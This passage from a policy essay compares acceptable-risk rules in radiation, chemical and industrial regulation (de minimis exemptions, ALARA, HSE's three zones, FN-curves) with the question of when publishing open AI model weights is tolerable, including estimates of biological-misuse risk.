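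The original scheme also had a collective limit. Regulators could exempt a practice without further analysis only if one year of the practice gave the whole population a collective dose of no more than about 1 man-sievert. Above that, they had to show that exemption was the best option after counting the cost of control. According to the ICRP draft, this condition never decided a case, because the individual limit was always stricter. The current criterion, which the IAEA quotes in its 2023 guide, has no collective limit.

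Removing the limit probably made little difference for laboratory sources and smoke detectors. But the limit was the part of the test that would catch a practice giving a tiny dose to a huge number of people. If 100 million people each received 1 microsievert a year, each dose would be well below the exemption level, but the linear model would predict five deaths a year.

### Below Regulatory Concern

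The United States tried a more generous exemption in the NRC's *Below Regulatory Concern; Policy Statement* (1990). It would have allowed slightly radioactive waste in ordinary landfills and slightly radioactive materials in consumer products. The limit for one person was 1 millirem a year from consumer products, 10 millirem from certain other practices, and 100 millirem from all exempted practices together. The collective limit for each practice was 1,000 person-rem (10 man-sieverts) a year, ten times the IAEA's figure.

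The table converts these and other annual doses at 5% per sievert.

| Annual dose | Where it applies | Risk of fatal cancer from one year's dose | Share of natural background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microsieverts (1 millirem) | IAEA exemption; NRC's 1990 limit for consumer products | 5 in 10 million | 0.5% |
| 100 microsieverts (10 millirem) | NRC's 1990 limit for certain other practices | 5 in a million | 5% |
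| 1 millisievert (100 millirem) | US limit for the public; NRC's 1990 cap on all exempted practices | 5 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 2 millisieverts (200 millirem) | Average natural background | 1 in 10,000 | 100% |
| 50 millisieverts (5 rem) | US limit for workers | 1 in 400 | 25 times |

The policy also reversed a 1965 rule that a consumer product containing radioactive material had to offer some social benefit, so a product could now be exempted even if it offered none.

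Opposition came quickly. Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published a critique titled *Definitely Not Below Regulatory Concern*. By 11 September, ten weeks after the policy appeared, the NRC (1990) was writing to Congress about two House bills that would let states, and in one case local governments, regulate waste the Commission had exempted. The NRC suspended the policy indefinitely in 1991, and Congress revoked it in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, along with a statement from 1986. The Act also confirmed that states could regulate the disposal of any low-level waste the NRC exempted in future. The NRC (1993) formally withdrew both statements the following August.

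The higher limit was part of the problem, because ten millirem a year for 70 years carries a risk of about 1 in 2,900. Whipple (1987), in *De Minimis Risk*, the proceedings of a 1985 workshop, summarises two studies of how American agencies had treated chemical carcinogens. Agencies usually regulated a lifetime risk above one in a million if the whole country bore it, or above about 1 in 10,000 if few people did. The NRC was therefore proposing to ignore a risk that other agencies would probably have regulated even in a small population.

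However, a lower dose limit might not have saved the policy, because the House bills were about who should decide. People living near a landfill would have received a dose without being asked, and perhaps without ever knowing. They might also have got nothing in return, since the NRC had dropped the benefit test. Their state governments could normally have objected on their behalf, but the NRC's exemption threatened to take that power away, which made the bills necessary.

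The NRC had reason to expect this, since it had helped sponsor the 1985 workshop. At the workshop, Joshua Menkes and Scott Frey asked who had the authority to set a *de minimis* number, and worried that many small risks would accumulate. Richard Ayres objected that such a policy would give "undeserved moral legitimacy" to the creation of small risks. Whipple himself thought public acceptance might matter most. Sheldon Meyers of the EPA said his agency preferred the phrase "below regulatory concern" because it described how an agency with limited staff set its priorities, without implying that society should not care about the risks. That distinction is real, but it would not change the dose received by residents near the landfill.

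The IAEA's exemption has lasted. Its individual limit equals the NRC's stricter one, and it still includes the benefit test. That test may not be why the exemption lasted, because IAEA standards are mostly advisory and never faced a vote in Congress. Still, a developer who defends an open-weight release only by saying that the marginal risk is small is asking for roughly the exemption the NRC offered in 1990, which required neither a benefit nor the agreement of the people at risk.

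### The linear model after the 2025 executive order

American rules combine the linear model with a duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The duty follows from the model. If every dose adds some risk, even a dose well under the legal limit is worth reducing when the reduction is cheap.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. It also told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which operators would need to take few further precautions. The NRC had rejected similar ideas in 2021, when it denied three petitions arguing that low doses might be good for people.

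The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule that keeps the linear model and drops ALARA. The agency found no alternative model with enough scientific support to regulate by. It cited a 2020 analysis that concluded a threshold for cancer, if one exists, is no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of what a worker may legally receive in a year. The agency therefore could not set a fixed limit that guaranteed no harm.

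The NRC proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which operators must take stronger measures as doses pass a series of set levels. The existing dose limits would stay, although operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases. The NRC objected that the word "reasonably" in ALARA had stopped having any effect, because operators had come to feel obliged to make any possible reduction, however small the dose and whatever the cost.

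That complaint is plausible, but the NRC expects the whole industry to save only about $9.5 million a year, not counting benefits it could not quantify. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* makes the opposing case and points out that the NRC has confirmed the science behind ALARA. If the rule takes effect, operators will no longer have a general duty to reduce doses that are harmful under the NRC's model. Such a policy can be defensible, but only because of the cost of further reductions, since the model gives no dose at which to stop.

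The Energy Department, which oversees some reactors, has already stopped using ALARA, according to Fortune (2026). The NRC took comments on its proposed rules until 31 August, and the American Institute of Physics reported that final rules were due in November. States have had a different role this time. In February the NRC (2026) told the association of state radiation regulators that NRC rules now had to go through White House review, which changed how and when the agency consulted outsiders.

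### Does the comparison with background carry over to models?

Natural radiation doses differ between regions by hundreds of microsieverts a year, yet people ignore this when they move house or go on holiday. The IAEA concluded from this behaviour that a dose much smaller than the natural variation is trivial.

People may ignore the variation because they have never heard of it, in which case their behaviour is poor evidence that they accept it. A natural dose is also not necessarily acceptable. About half of the 2 millisieverts comes from radon, a gas that seeps from the ground into buildings, and the IAEA noted in 1988 that experts were already recommending controls on it.

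The comparison also doesn't reduce the added risk. Under the linear model, 10 microsieverts adds a 5 in 10 million risk of death whether a person's natural dose is 1 millisievert or 5. At 5% per sievert, natural background would cause about 33,000 deaths a year in a country of 330 million people. An extra death would still occur, even though it would be harder to notice among so many.

Developers who point to existing models have a better argument in this respect, because equally capable models largely replace one another, whereas radiation doses add up. In the hospital example, the first release reduced the risk that the second one added, but natural background radiation never reduces the risk from an additional dose. The argument weakens if the new model is more capable, cheaper to run or easier to modify, since attackers then gain something by switching.

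But natural background is a better baseline than the pool of available models because it stays fixed. A diagram in the ICRP draft shows background as a flat line and the dose from a new practice as a step above it. Exempting the practice does not raise the line. If a hundred exempted sources each gave the same person 10 microsieverts a year, the total would be 1 millisievert, and a regulator could see that it had reached half of natural background. Published models, by contrast, become part of the baseline against which developers judge the next release. A hundred releases could each add very little to the pool as it stood at the time, and none of the comparisons would show how far the total had risen.

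The IAEA excludes fallout from past atmospheric weapons tests from its radiation standards, just as it excludes natural cosmic rays at ground level, because nobody can control either. The exclusion applies regardless of dose, so it does not imply that the dose is trivial or that the tests were acceptable. A government can leave old fallout unregulated and still oppose a new test. Weights that are already public are similarly beyond control, which is a good reason not to spend money trying to recall them but does not show that publishing new weights would be harmless.

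## Acceptable risk: upper limits, lower limits and the weighing of benefits

The exemptions for packaging chemicals and trace radiation cover only trivial risks. For larger risks, a regulator has to decide how much risk people should bear and whether costs or benefits can justify it. In the 1980s, two court cases about industrial chemicals made American agencies answer these questions openly.

### Benzene and the meaning of "significant"

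Benzene, a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace rules, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It did not estimate how many workers this would save. OSHA's policy was that no amount of a carcinogen is safe, so employers had to reduce exposure as far as they could without ruining their industry.

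The U.S. Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new benzene limit in 1980. The leading opinion held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to find that the risk under the existing one was significant. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well want to reduce it.

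The two examples are a factor of a million apart, and the Court left OSHA to choose a point between them. Their units also differ, since one is the risk from a single drink and the other is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who took four drinks a day for 70 years would take about 100,000 drinks, with a total risk of about 1 in 10,000.

OSHA might well have passed the Court's test. Industry witnesses had testified that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is a risk of 1 in 90,000 a year for each worker, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, which is close to the Court's example of a significant risk. But OSHA had refused to rely on this estimate and had offered none of its own. It later made its own estimates and in 1987 adopted the same limit of 1 part per million.

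The Court also placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Congress could have placed the burden on industry, as it had for food additives. The Court did let OSHA lean towards caution where the science was uncertain. It added that OSHA could keep testing workers exposed to less than the limit and tighten the limit if it proved too lax, whereas a regulator of open weights could not undo a release that proved too risky.

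### The EPA's two steps

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, causes cancer. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit such pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". The EPA could not identify a harmless level, and a limit of zero would have closed whole industries. It therefore mandated the best available control technology, but not stricter controls whose extra cost would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

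The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this approach in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). At the hearing, the judges asked about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The EPA's lawyer replied that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much. The court ruled that the EPA must first use health evidence alone to decide what level is safe. Only then could it consider cost and feasibility in deciding how far below that level to set the limit. Like the Supreme Court, the judges accepted that a safe level could carry some risk.

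Marchant and Danzeisen (1989), in *"Acceptable" Risk for Hazardous Air Pollutants*, describe what followed as the EPA's first explicit attempt to define acceptable risk. The agency proposed four tests. It could limit the most exposed person's lifetime risk to 1 in 10,000 or to 1 in a million, limit the total to one cancer case a year, or judge each case separately. The final rule, the EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), drew on all of them:

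1. The EPA decides what is acceptable for health. It estimates the cancer risk of someone who breathes the highest outdoor concentration all day for 70 years, and presumes that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. It can still reject a lower risk, for example because many people are exposed.
2. The EPA sets the legal limit, now considering cost and feasibility as well. It tries to bring as many people as possible down to a lifetime risk of about 1 in a million.

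The EPA applied the rule to several sources of benzene. Some storage tanks exposed their nearest neighbours to a cancer risk as high as 4 in 10,000, and new controls would reduce it to 3 in 100,000. At plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, the highest risk was already 2 in 100,000, and the EPA expected their emissions to cause one cancer nationwide every 300 years. Further controls at these plants would have cost about $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1%, and the EPA did not require them. If cancers fell in proportion to emissions, each case prevented would have cost at least $6 billion. Congress kept the two-step approach when it rewrote this part of the Clean Air Act in 1990.

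The EPA's two numbers are close to the limits American agencies were already following in practice. In their 1987 review of 132 federal decisions on carcinogens, Travis and colleagues found that agencies had always acted when a person's lifetime risk exceeded about 4 in 1,000, and almost never when it was below 1 in a million. Between these levels, agencies usually acted if saving a life would cost less than about $2 million. This is evidence of what officials would accept, not necessarily of what the people exposed would have chosen.

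### Britain's three zones

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has extended the three zones of nuclear regulation to other hazards. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) again uses an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and a lower limit of 1 in a million a year for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. For workers, the lower limit is the same, but the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE treats all three numbers as guidelines.

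These are yearly risks, whereas the EPA's are for a lifetime. The table converts them, using 45 years for workers and 70 for everyone else.

| Limit | As stated | Expected deaths or cancers per 100,000 people over that time |
|---|---|---|
| HSE upper limit, workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | about 4,400 |
| HSE upper limit, public | 1 in 10,000 a year | about 700 |
| HSE lower limit | 1 in a million a year | about 7 |
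| EPA presumptive limit, most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 10 |
| EPA goal for as many people as possible | 1 in a million per lifetime | 0.1 |

HSE's lower limit is therefore about as strict as the EPA's upper limit. The comparison is rough, because HSE counts deaths, while the EPA counts cancers and deliberately overestimates them.

The upper limits rarely affect decisions. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The duty to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" matters more. Under the 1949 case *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, an employer must take a precaution unless it can prove that the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

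Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 200 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death every year and will run for another 20 years. The expected number of deaths is 200 × 20 ÷ 100,000, or 0.04. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so removing the risk would be worth about £40,000. The owner would probably have to buy a £60,000 device that removed it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The owner could probably refuse to spend £4 million, which is 100 times the benefit.

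HSE expects operators to reduce risks in the unacceptable zone almost regardless of cost. The duty to reduce risk also applies to broadly acceptable risks, although following established good practice is usually enough. The British lower limit is therefore not a true *de minimis* level. HSE still relies on the scheme and describes its principles as unaltered. In June 2025 it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change those principles (HSE, 2025).

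### Laws that forbid weighing and laws that require it

American laws differ in how much they let a regulator consider besides health.

| Law | What the regulator considers |
|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | Only whether the additive causes cancer |
| Clean Air Act, national standards for common pollutants | Health only |
| Clean Air Act, hazardous pollutants (after the 1987 ruling) | Health first, then cost and feasibility |
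| Safe Drinking Water Act | Health for the goal, then cost and feasibility for the legal limit |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Whether the risk is significant, then what industry can feasibly do |
| Federal pesticide law | Economic, social and environmental costs and benefits |

In the vinyl chloride case, the D.C. Circuit noted that Congress had firmly excluded cost from the standards for common pollutants. According to a Senate report, polluters should meet the standard "or be closed down". A regulator can also state an ideal without enforcing it, as the EPA did for drinking water. In a separate decision, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), judges let the EPA set recommended levels of zero for five known or probable carcinogens. Water companies had to meet only the separate, enforceable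 limits.

A rule like the Delaney Clause, which makes regulators ignore both the size of a risk and the benefits, would not suit general-purpose AI models. Almost any capable model could help someone do harm, so such a rule would forbid nearly every release.

Weighing risks against benefits, with no fixed limit on risk, works better for a pesticide than for a model. A pesticide's label specifies the crop and the dose, so a regulator can estimate what farmers gain and what the chemical does to other people. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so its supporters could add up benefits across the whole economy until the total seemed to justify almost any danger to bystanders. HSE similarly objects that relying on costs and benefits alone puts no upper limit on the risk to one person.

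The EPA's rule and the British scheme avoid both problems because the regulator sets a maximum risk without regard to benefits and weighs costs and benefits only below it. This approach best suits a general-purpose model, provided someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the maximum.

Anyone who weighs benefits should measure them against the same baseline as the risk. If a release adds little risk because similar weights are already public, it probably adds little benefit for the same reason. If the developer already hosts the model, the benefit of publishing the weights is only what people gain from holding their own copy, such as privacy or the ability to study the model.

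### Safety factors

Engineers design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. Congress borrowed this idea when it called for a "margin of safety" in the Clean Air Act of 1970, according to Thompson's *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation*. Toxicologists were already using a similar margin, the hundredfold safety factor.

The conventional safety factor of 100 is the product of two factors of ten. One allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than most. Regulators use a larger factor when the data are poor. Since 1996, American law has required an extra factor of ten to protect children from pesticides, unless reliable data show that a smaller factor is safe.

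Both tenfold safety factors have counterparts in the testing of AI models. Attackers may get more out of a model than its testers did, and some attackers are far more skilled than others. But dividing a capability score by 100 makes no sense, because a model that scores 60% on a biology test is not a hundred times as dangerous as one that scores 0.6%. A developer can instead build a safety margin into the test by retraining the model for harmful tasks and giving it better tools than most attackers have. The developer can also set the capability threshold well below the level it considers dangerous.

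### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

A developer needs some idea of how much risk comes with each level of capability before it can set a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues propose that the developer first choose a risk threshold, then map the ways a capability could lead to harm. The developer can use this map, called a risk model, to look for the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold without further safeguards.

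Suppose a regulator decides that a release may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a certain kind of biological attack. Intelligence agencies expect two groups a year to attempt one, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success using existing tools. The release may then raise each group's chance by at most 1 in 20,000, from 1 in 1,000 to 1.05 in 1,000. The developer would set its capability threshold at the level expected to cause this increase. No trial could measure such a small change directly, so the developer would have to combine tests of separate steps with expert judgement.

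Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. Capability thresholds for hacking and for biology have no common unit, so a company could accept much more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Measuring both in expected deaths or economic damage would let it compare them. A limit chosen in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that an inconvenient result is acceptable after all.

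They concede that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the attackers. A company might also produce a low estimate to pass. One remedy they suggest is to have different experts estimate each stage of an attack, without asking any of them for the total. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. This is sensible given such poor estimates, but it weakens the argument about inconvenient results, because a company could keep a lax capability threshold by calling the risk estimate unreliable.

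Choosing the number is also hard. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators went further and estimated how much benefit to society justifies one expected death, using a ratio from aviation and measuring the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue leaves out benefits such as scientific advances. It would miss even more of the value of open weights, which people can usually download for free.

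### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues applies the three zones to open weights. It borrows its "red lines", which are outcomes that developers must not allow, and its "yellow lines", which are early warnings, from a general framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI. To adapt them to open weights, a developer considers four dimensions:

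- *Deployment environment* is where and how people will use the model. A company with a hosted model can enforce the same conditions everywhere, but anyone can put downloaded weights into a hospital system or a private project.
- *Threat source* is who or what might cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like a developer's own.
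- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do without its safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced team could get out of them through further training.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Relevant defences include cybersecurity and the screening of DNA orders.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and a model crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what society can absorb, which is the fourth dimension. The developer then puts the release in a green, yellow or red zone, matching the three British categories. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights in full but still has to supply documentation and watch for reported problems. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts the release, and both the developer and hosting platforms must take precautions. A model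 that crosses a red line goes into the red zone, and its release is suspended until the developer has evaluated it again. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release.

Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models because a hosted model's safeguards reduce some of its risk. Suppose a company's monitoring and refusals stop nine out of ten attempts at misuse. If it published the weights and people made the same attempts, ten times as many would succeed. Publishing also gives the model to all four groups of users at once, with no way to exclude any of them. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is smaller in practice, since some companies let customers retrain hosted models in ways that override the safeguards.

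This is a good argument for a lower threshold, but the framework gives no figure for how much lower. It also has no numerical boundaries between the zones, and Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. Two developers could therefore place the same model in different zones without either clearly breaking the rules. HSE's numbers are also only guidelines, but a plant owner who departs from them has to explain a difference that others can see.

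Tse and colleagues note that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the society that receives it, but published weights reach every society at once. The EPA starts its assessments with the most exposed person, and the equivalent for open weights would be the country least able to defend itself. A threshold based on the developer's own country could be much too high for the least resilient one.

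### Who can accept a risk for other people

The law review article *Acceptable Cancer Risk* recounts how William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA, popularised the distinction between risk assessment, which means estimating a risk, and risk management, which means deciding what to do about it. A developer knows its own model well enough to do much of the assessment. It has a weaker claim to decide what risk is acceptable, because it gains from the release while most of the people at risk have no connection to it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to make that decision.

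Regulators need authority from elected politicians. In the benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that Congress might have handed over more power than the Constitution allows if it had let OSHA act without finding a significant risk. HSE took its reference point for accidents that kill many people from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Members of Parliament had discussed the danger there, and ministers had judged it just tolerable.

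The people exposed to a misused model are more like the neighbours of a chemical plant than its workers, who receive wages and can look for another job. Most of them live outside the developer's country. The EPA usually counts the people within 50 kilometres of a factory, nearly all of whom can vote for the government that regulates it, but someone in Kenya has no vote in the United States or China, where developers publish many of the most capable open weights.

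Tse and colleagues expect actors with different risk tolerances to reach different conclusions about the same model. Each government can try to enforce its own conclusion about a hosted model within its borders, but for open weights the most permissive decision applies to everyone. If ten developers had equally capable models and nine judged them too dangerous to publish, the tenth could still decide for all of them by publishing. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives governments a common set of radiation limits, but no organisation has done the same for model weights. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel said that shared risk thresholds were urgently needed.

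## Limits for rare catastrophes and deliberate misuse

A limit on each person's risk works poorly for events that kill many people at once. Suppose a release adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. Averaged over the world's 8 billion people, each person's added chance of death is 1 in 8 billion a year, 8,000 times below the level that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. The figure would be the same for a release that reliably killed one person a year. Some regulators of chemical plants have therefore also limited how often an accident may kill a given number of people.

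### Frequency-number curves

To check a plant against such a limit, engineers list its possible accidents and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. For each number of deaths N, they add up the yearly frequencies of all accidents that would kill at least N people. Plotting this total against N gives a *frequency-number curve*, or FN-curve. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the plant passes if its whole curve lies below the line.

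A typical limit line has the form:

*F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α*

Here F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, explains that a line with α = 1 is risk neutral, because an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. With α = 2 it has to be a hundred times rarer, which makes the line risk averse.

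Britain set its limit at a single point. HSE regards an industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's guidance for its inspectors, since withdrawn, extended this point into a line with α = 1, so C = 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01. The Dutch line for hazardous installations has C = 0.001 and α = 2, so the frequency must stay below 0.001 divided by the square of the number of deaths.

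| Deaths in one accident | British point, extended (most frequent allowed, per year) | Dutch line (most frequent allowed, per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 trillion |

The hypothetical release has an expected toll of one death a year. It passes the original British test because its chance of killing 50 or more people is 1/200 of the limit. But the catastrophe it risks is 100 times as likely as the extended British line allows, and a billion times as likely as the Dutch line does. For an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance, the extended British line allows up to 10,000 deaths and the Dutch line allows up to 31.

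Nobody designed these lines for disasters that kill a million people. HSE warned that its criterion might not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. For a disaster with a million deaths, the Dutch line would require a developer to show that it would happen less than once in 1,000 trillion years, and no evidence could support such a claim.

Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing from a Dutch network of safety specialists, describes the Dutch line as a guide value that left local authorities some discretion. They could approve a plant above the line if they gave reasons, and they had to justify the risk even below it. The government later decided that the curve meant little to officials and residents. Since 2024, the law has relied instead on zones around hazardous sites where an accident could kill people indoors.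 The old value is still used in places. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) tells planners to calculate the group risk when a development might exceed it.

### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

Under the Dutch line, an accident that kills a million people must be a trillion times rarer than one that kills a single person, as if each death in the larger accident mattered a million times more.

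The usual justification is that the public dreads large accidents. But Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed the evidence in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* and found that most people asked to choose between risks with the same expected deaths preferred the more catastrophic one. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point to this preference, three point to an aversion to catastrophe, and three are mixed.

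The wording of a question can reverse the answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose a response to a hypothetical disease that threatened 600 people. When the choice was between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, 78% took the gamble. When the same options were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome.

These surveys are weak evidence about how a regulator should weigh a million deaths, because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. People's concern also often fails to grow with the number of victims, a pattern called psychic numbing. *The More Who Die, the Less We Care* (Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues) looked for this pattern in news articles and social media posts.

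A better argument is that a large accident destroys more than the individual lives. Rheinberger and Treich cite the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly when one of the four available aircraft is defective. Each person's risk is the same whether they travel together or apart, but travelling together almost removes the chance that some will be left to mourn the others. The American president and vice president travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

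An epidemic with a million victims is more like the second case, because hospitals, food supplies and governments all depend on enough people staying alive and well. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million. He would give priority to the one-in-a-million risk, because losing most of a country's population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, by Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, adds a demographic reason. In its simulations, a single disaster reduced the population more over time than the same number of deaths spread over many years.

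Some extra weight for very large disasters is therefore reasonable, but none of this supports squaring the number of deaths. A Dutch flood-defence committee proposed a less severe formula, which adds three standard deviations to the expected yearly deaths. For the invented release, the standard deviation is about 1,000, so the total is about 3,001. The committee's limit for a risk imposed on people who get no benefit from it is 1, so the release would exceed the limit by a factor of about 3,000 instead of a billion.

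Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to all limit lines because they find them inconsistent and capable of leading to unreasonable conclusions. For example, a plant whose curve runs just under the extended British line from 1 to 1,000 deaths passes, although it has an expected toll of about 0.075 deaths a year. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 100 people once in 5,000 years fails, although its expected toll is lower, at 0.02 deaths a year. Evans and Verlander propose that regulators minimise expected harm instead, giving larger accidents more weight if society really considers them worse. HSE's withdrawn guidance also moved towards using expected deaths, after research cast doubt on explicitly giving larger accidents extra weight.

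### Attackers choose

Attackers can study a defence and look for a way around it, whereas a chemical's effect on the body stays the same however regulators test for it. The frequency of attacks is also harder to estimate than that of accidents, because engineers have records of thousands of storage tanks but nobody has a comparable record of mass-casualty attacks carried out with AI. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) reports that developers and government AI institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern.

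Security analysts often estimate the risk of an attack with a simple formula:

*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

In 2008, American agencies were estimating the risk of terrorist attacks by multiplying threat (the chance that someone attempts an attack), vulnerability (the chance that the attempt succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it does), and using the results to decide which infrastructure to protect. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this method that year in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*.

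One of his objections is that the three factors tend to rise and fall together. Suppose analysts think a group is equally likely to be unskilled or skilled:

| | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled group | 2% | 1% | 10 | 0.002 |
| Skilled group | 20% | 20% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Average | 11% | 10.5% | 505 | 20 |

Multiplying the three averages gives about 5.8 expected deaths, less than a third of the correct figure of 20.

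Cox's more fundamental objection is that analysts cannot treat threat as a fixed quantity, because it depends on what attackers want, what they know and what the defender has done. Guarding one target, for example, may send attackers to another. He prefers models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses the defence that leaves the attacker worst off.

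People who still use the formula have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Analysts can avoid the averaging mistake by calculating the risk for each type of attacker separately, as in the table. Models of an attacker's best response also need assumptions about the attacker's goals and knowledge, which are no easier to observe than probabilities. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) examined the dispute over the US government's bioterrorism assessments and concluded that no single method was likely to be enough. An agency dividing a budget still needs to estimate which attacks are more likely.

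For open weights, a developer can use the formula only if it accounts for how the release changes the number of attempts. In the earlier example of a biological attack, two groups a year each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a release that raised this to 1.05 in 1,000 just met a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the added risk. If publicity from the release also persuaded a third group to try, the added risk would be 1.15 in 1,000, more than eleven times the limit. No test of the model's capabilities would detect the extra attempt. Attackers can also keep experimenting with the weights for years after the release.

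Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should describe the attackers they have in mind before they test a model. He proposes six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would then at least know which attackers a reassuring result covers. A test with novices working for a week, for instance, is weak evidence of what a funded team with a laboratory and two years could do. However, developers cannot learn from these profiles how many such groups exist, and the estimate of total risk depends heavily on that number.

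### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, soon published a rare numerical estimate of the harm from releasing the weights of models that could do this. His figure was about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty.

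Most of the expected deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. He uses COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, as his model and thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 deaths a year would require either an increase of about 0.33% or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic, and Greenblatt stresses that the worst outcomes account for much of the risk.

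The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- In the world without the release, nobody else publishes such a model, and companies with hosted models have good safeguards against this misuse.
- Enough people who are at least slightly competent want to cause a pandemic. Greenblatt considers this number very uncertain. He also worries that a well-publicised attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do.
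- Defences stay roughly as they are. Much stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA would lower the figure.

If a similar model is already public, the marginal risk could be far smaller. Separately, researchers use laboratory trials to try to determine whether a particular model helps amateurs enough to count.

Greenblatt's estimate implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 80,000 for an average person, which falls in Britain's tolerable zone. But a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 30 million deaths is five times the frequency that Britain's Health and Safety Executive allows for an accident that kills 50. Under the British scheme, the release would therefore be unacceptable unless there were exceptional reasons for it.

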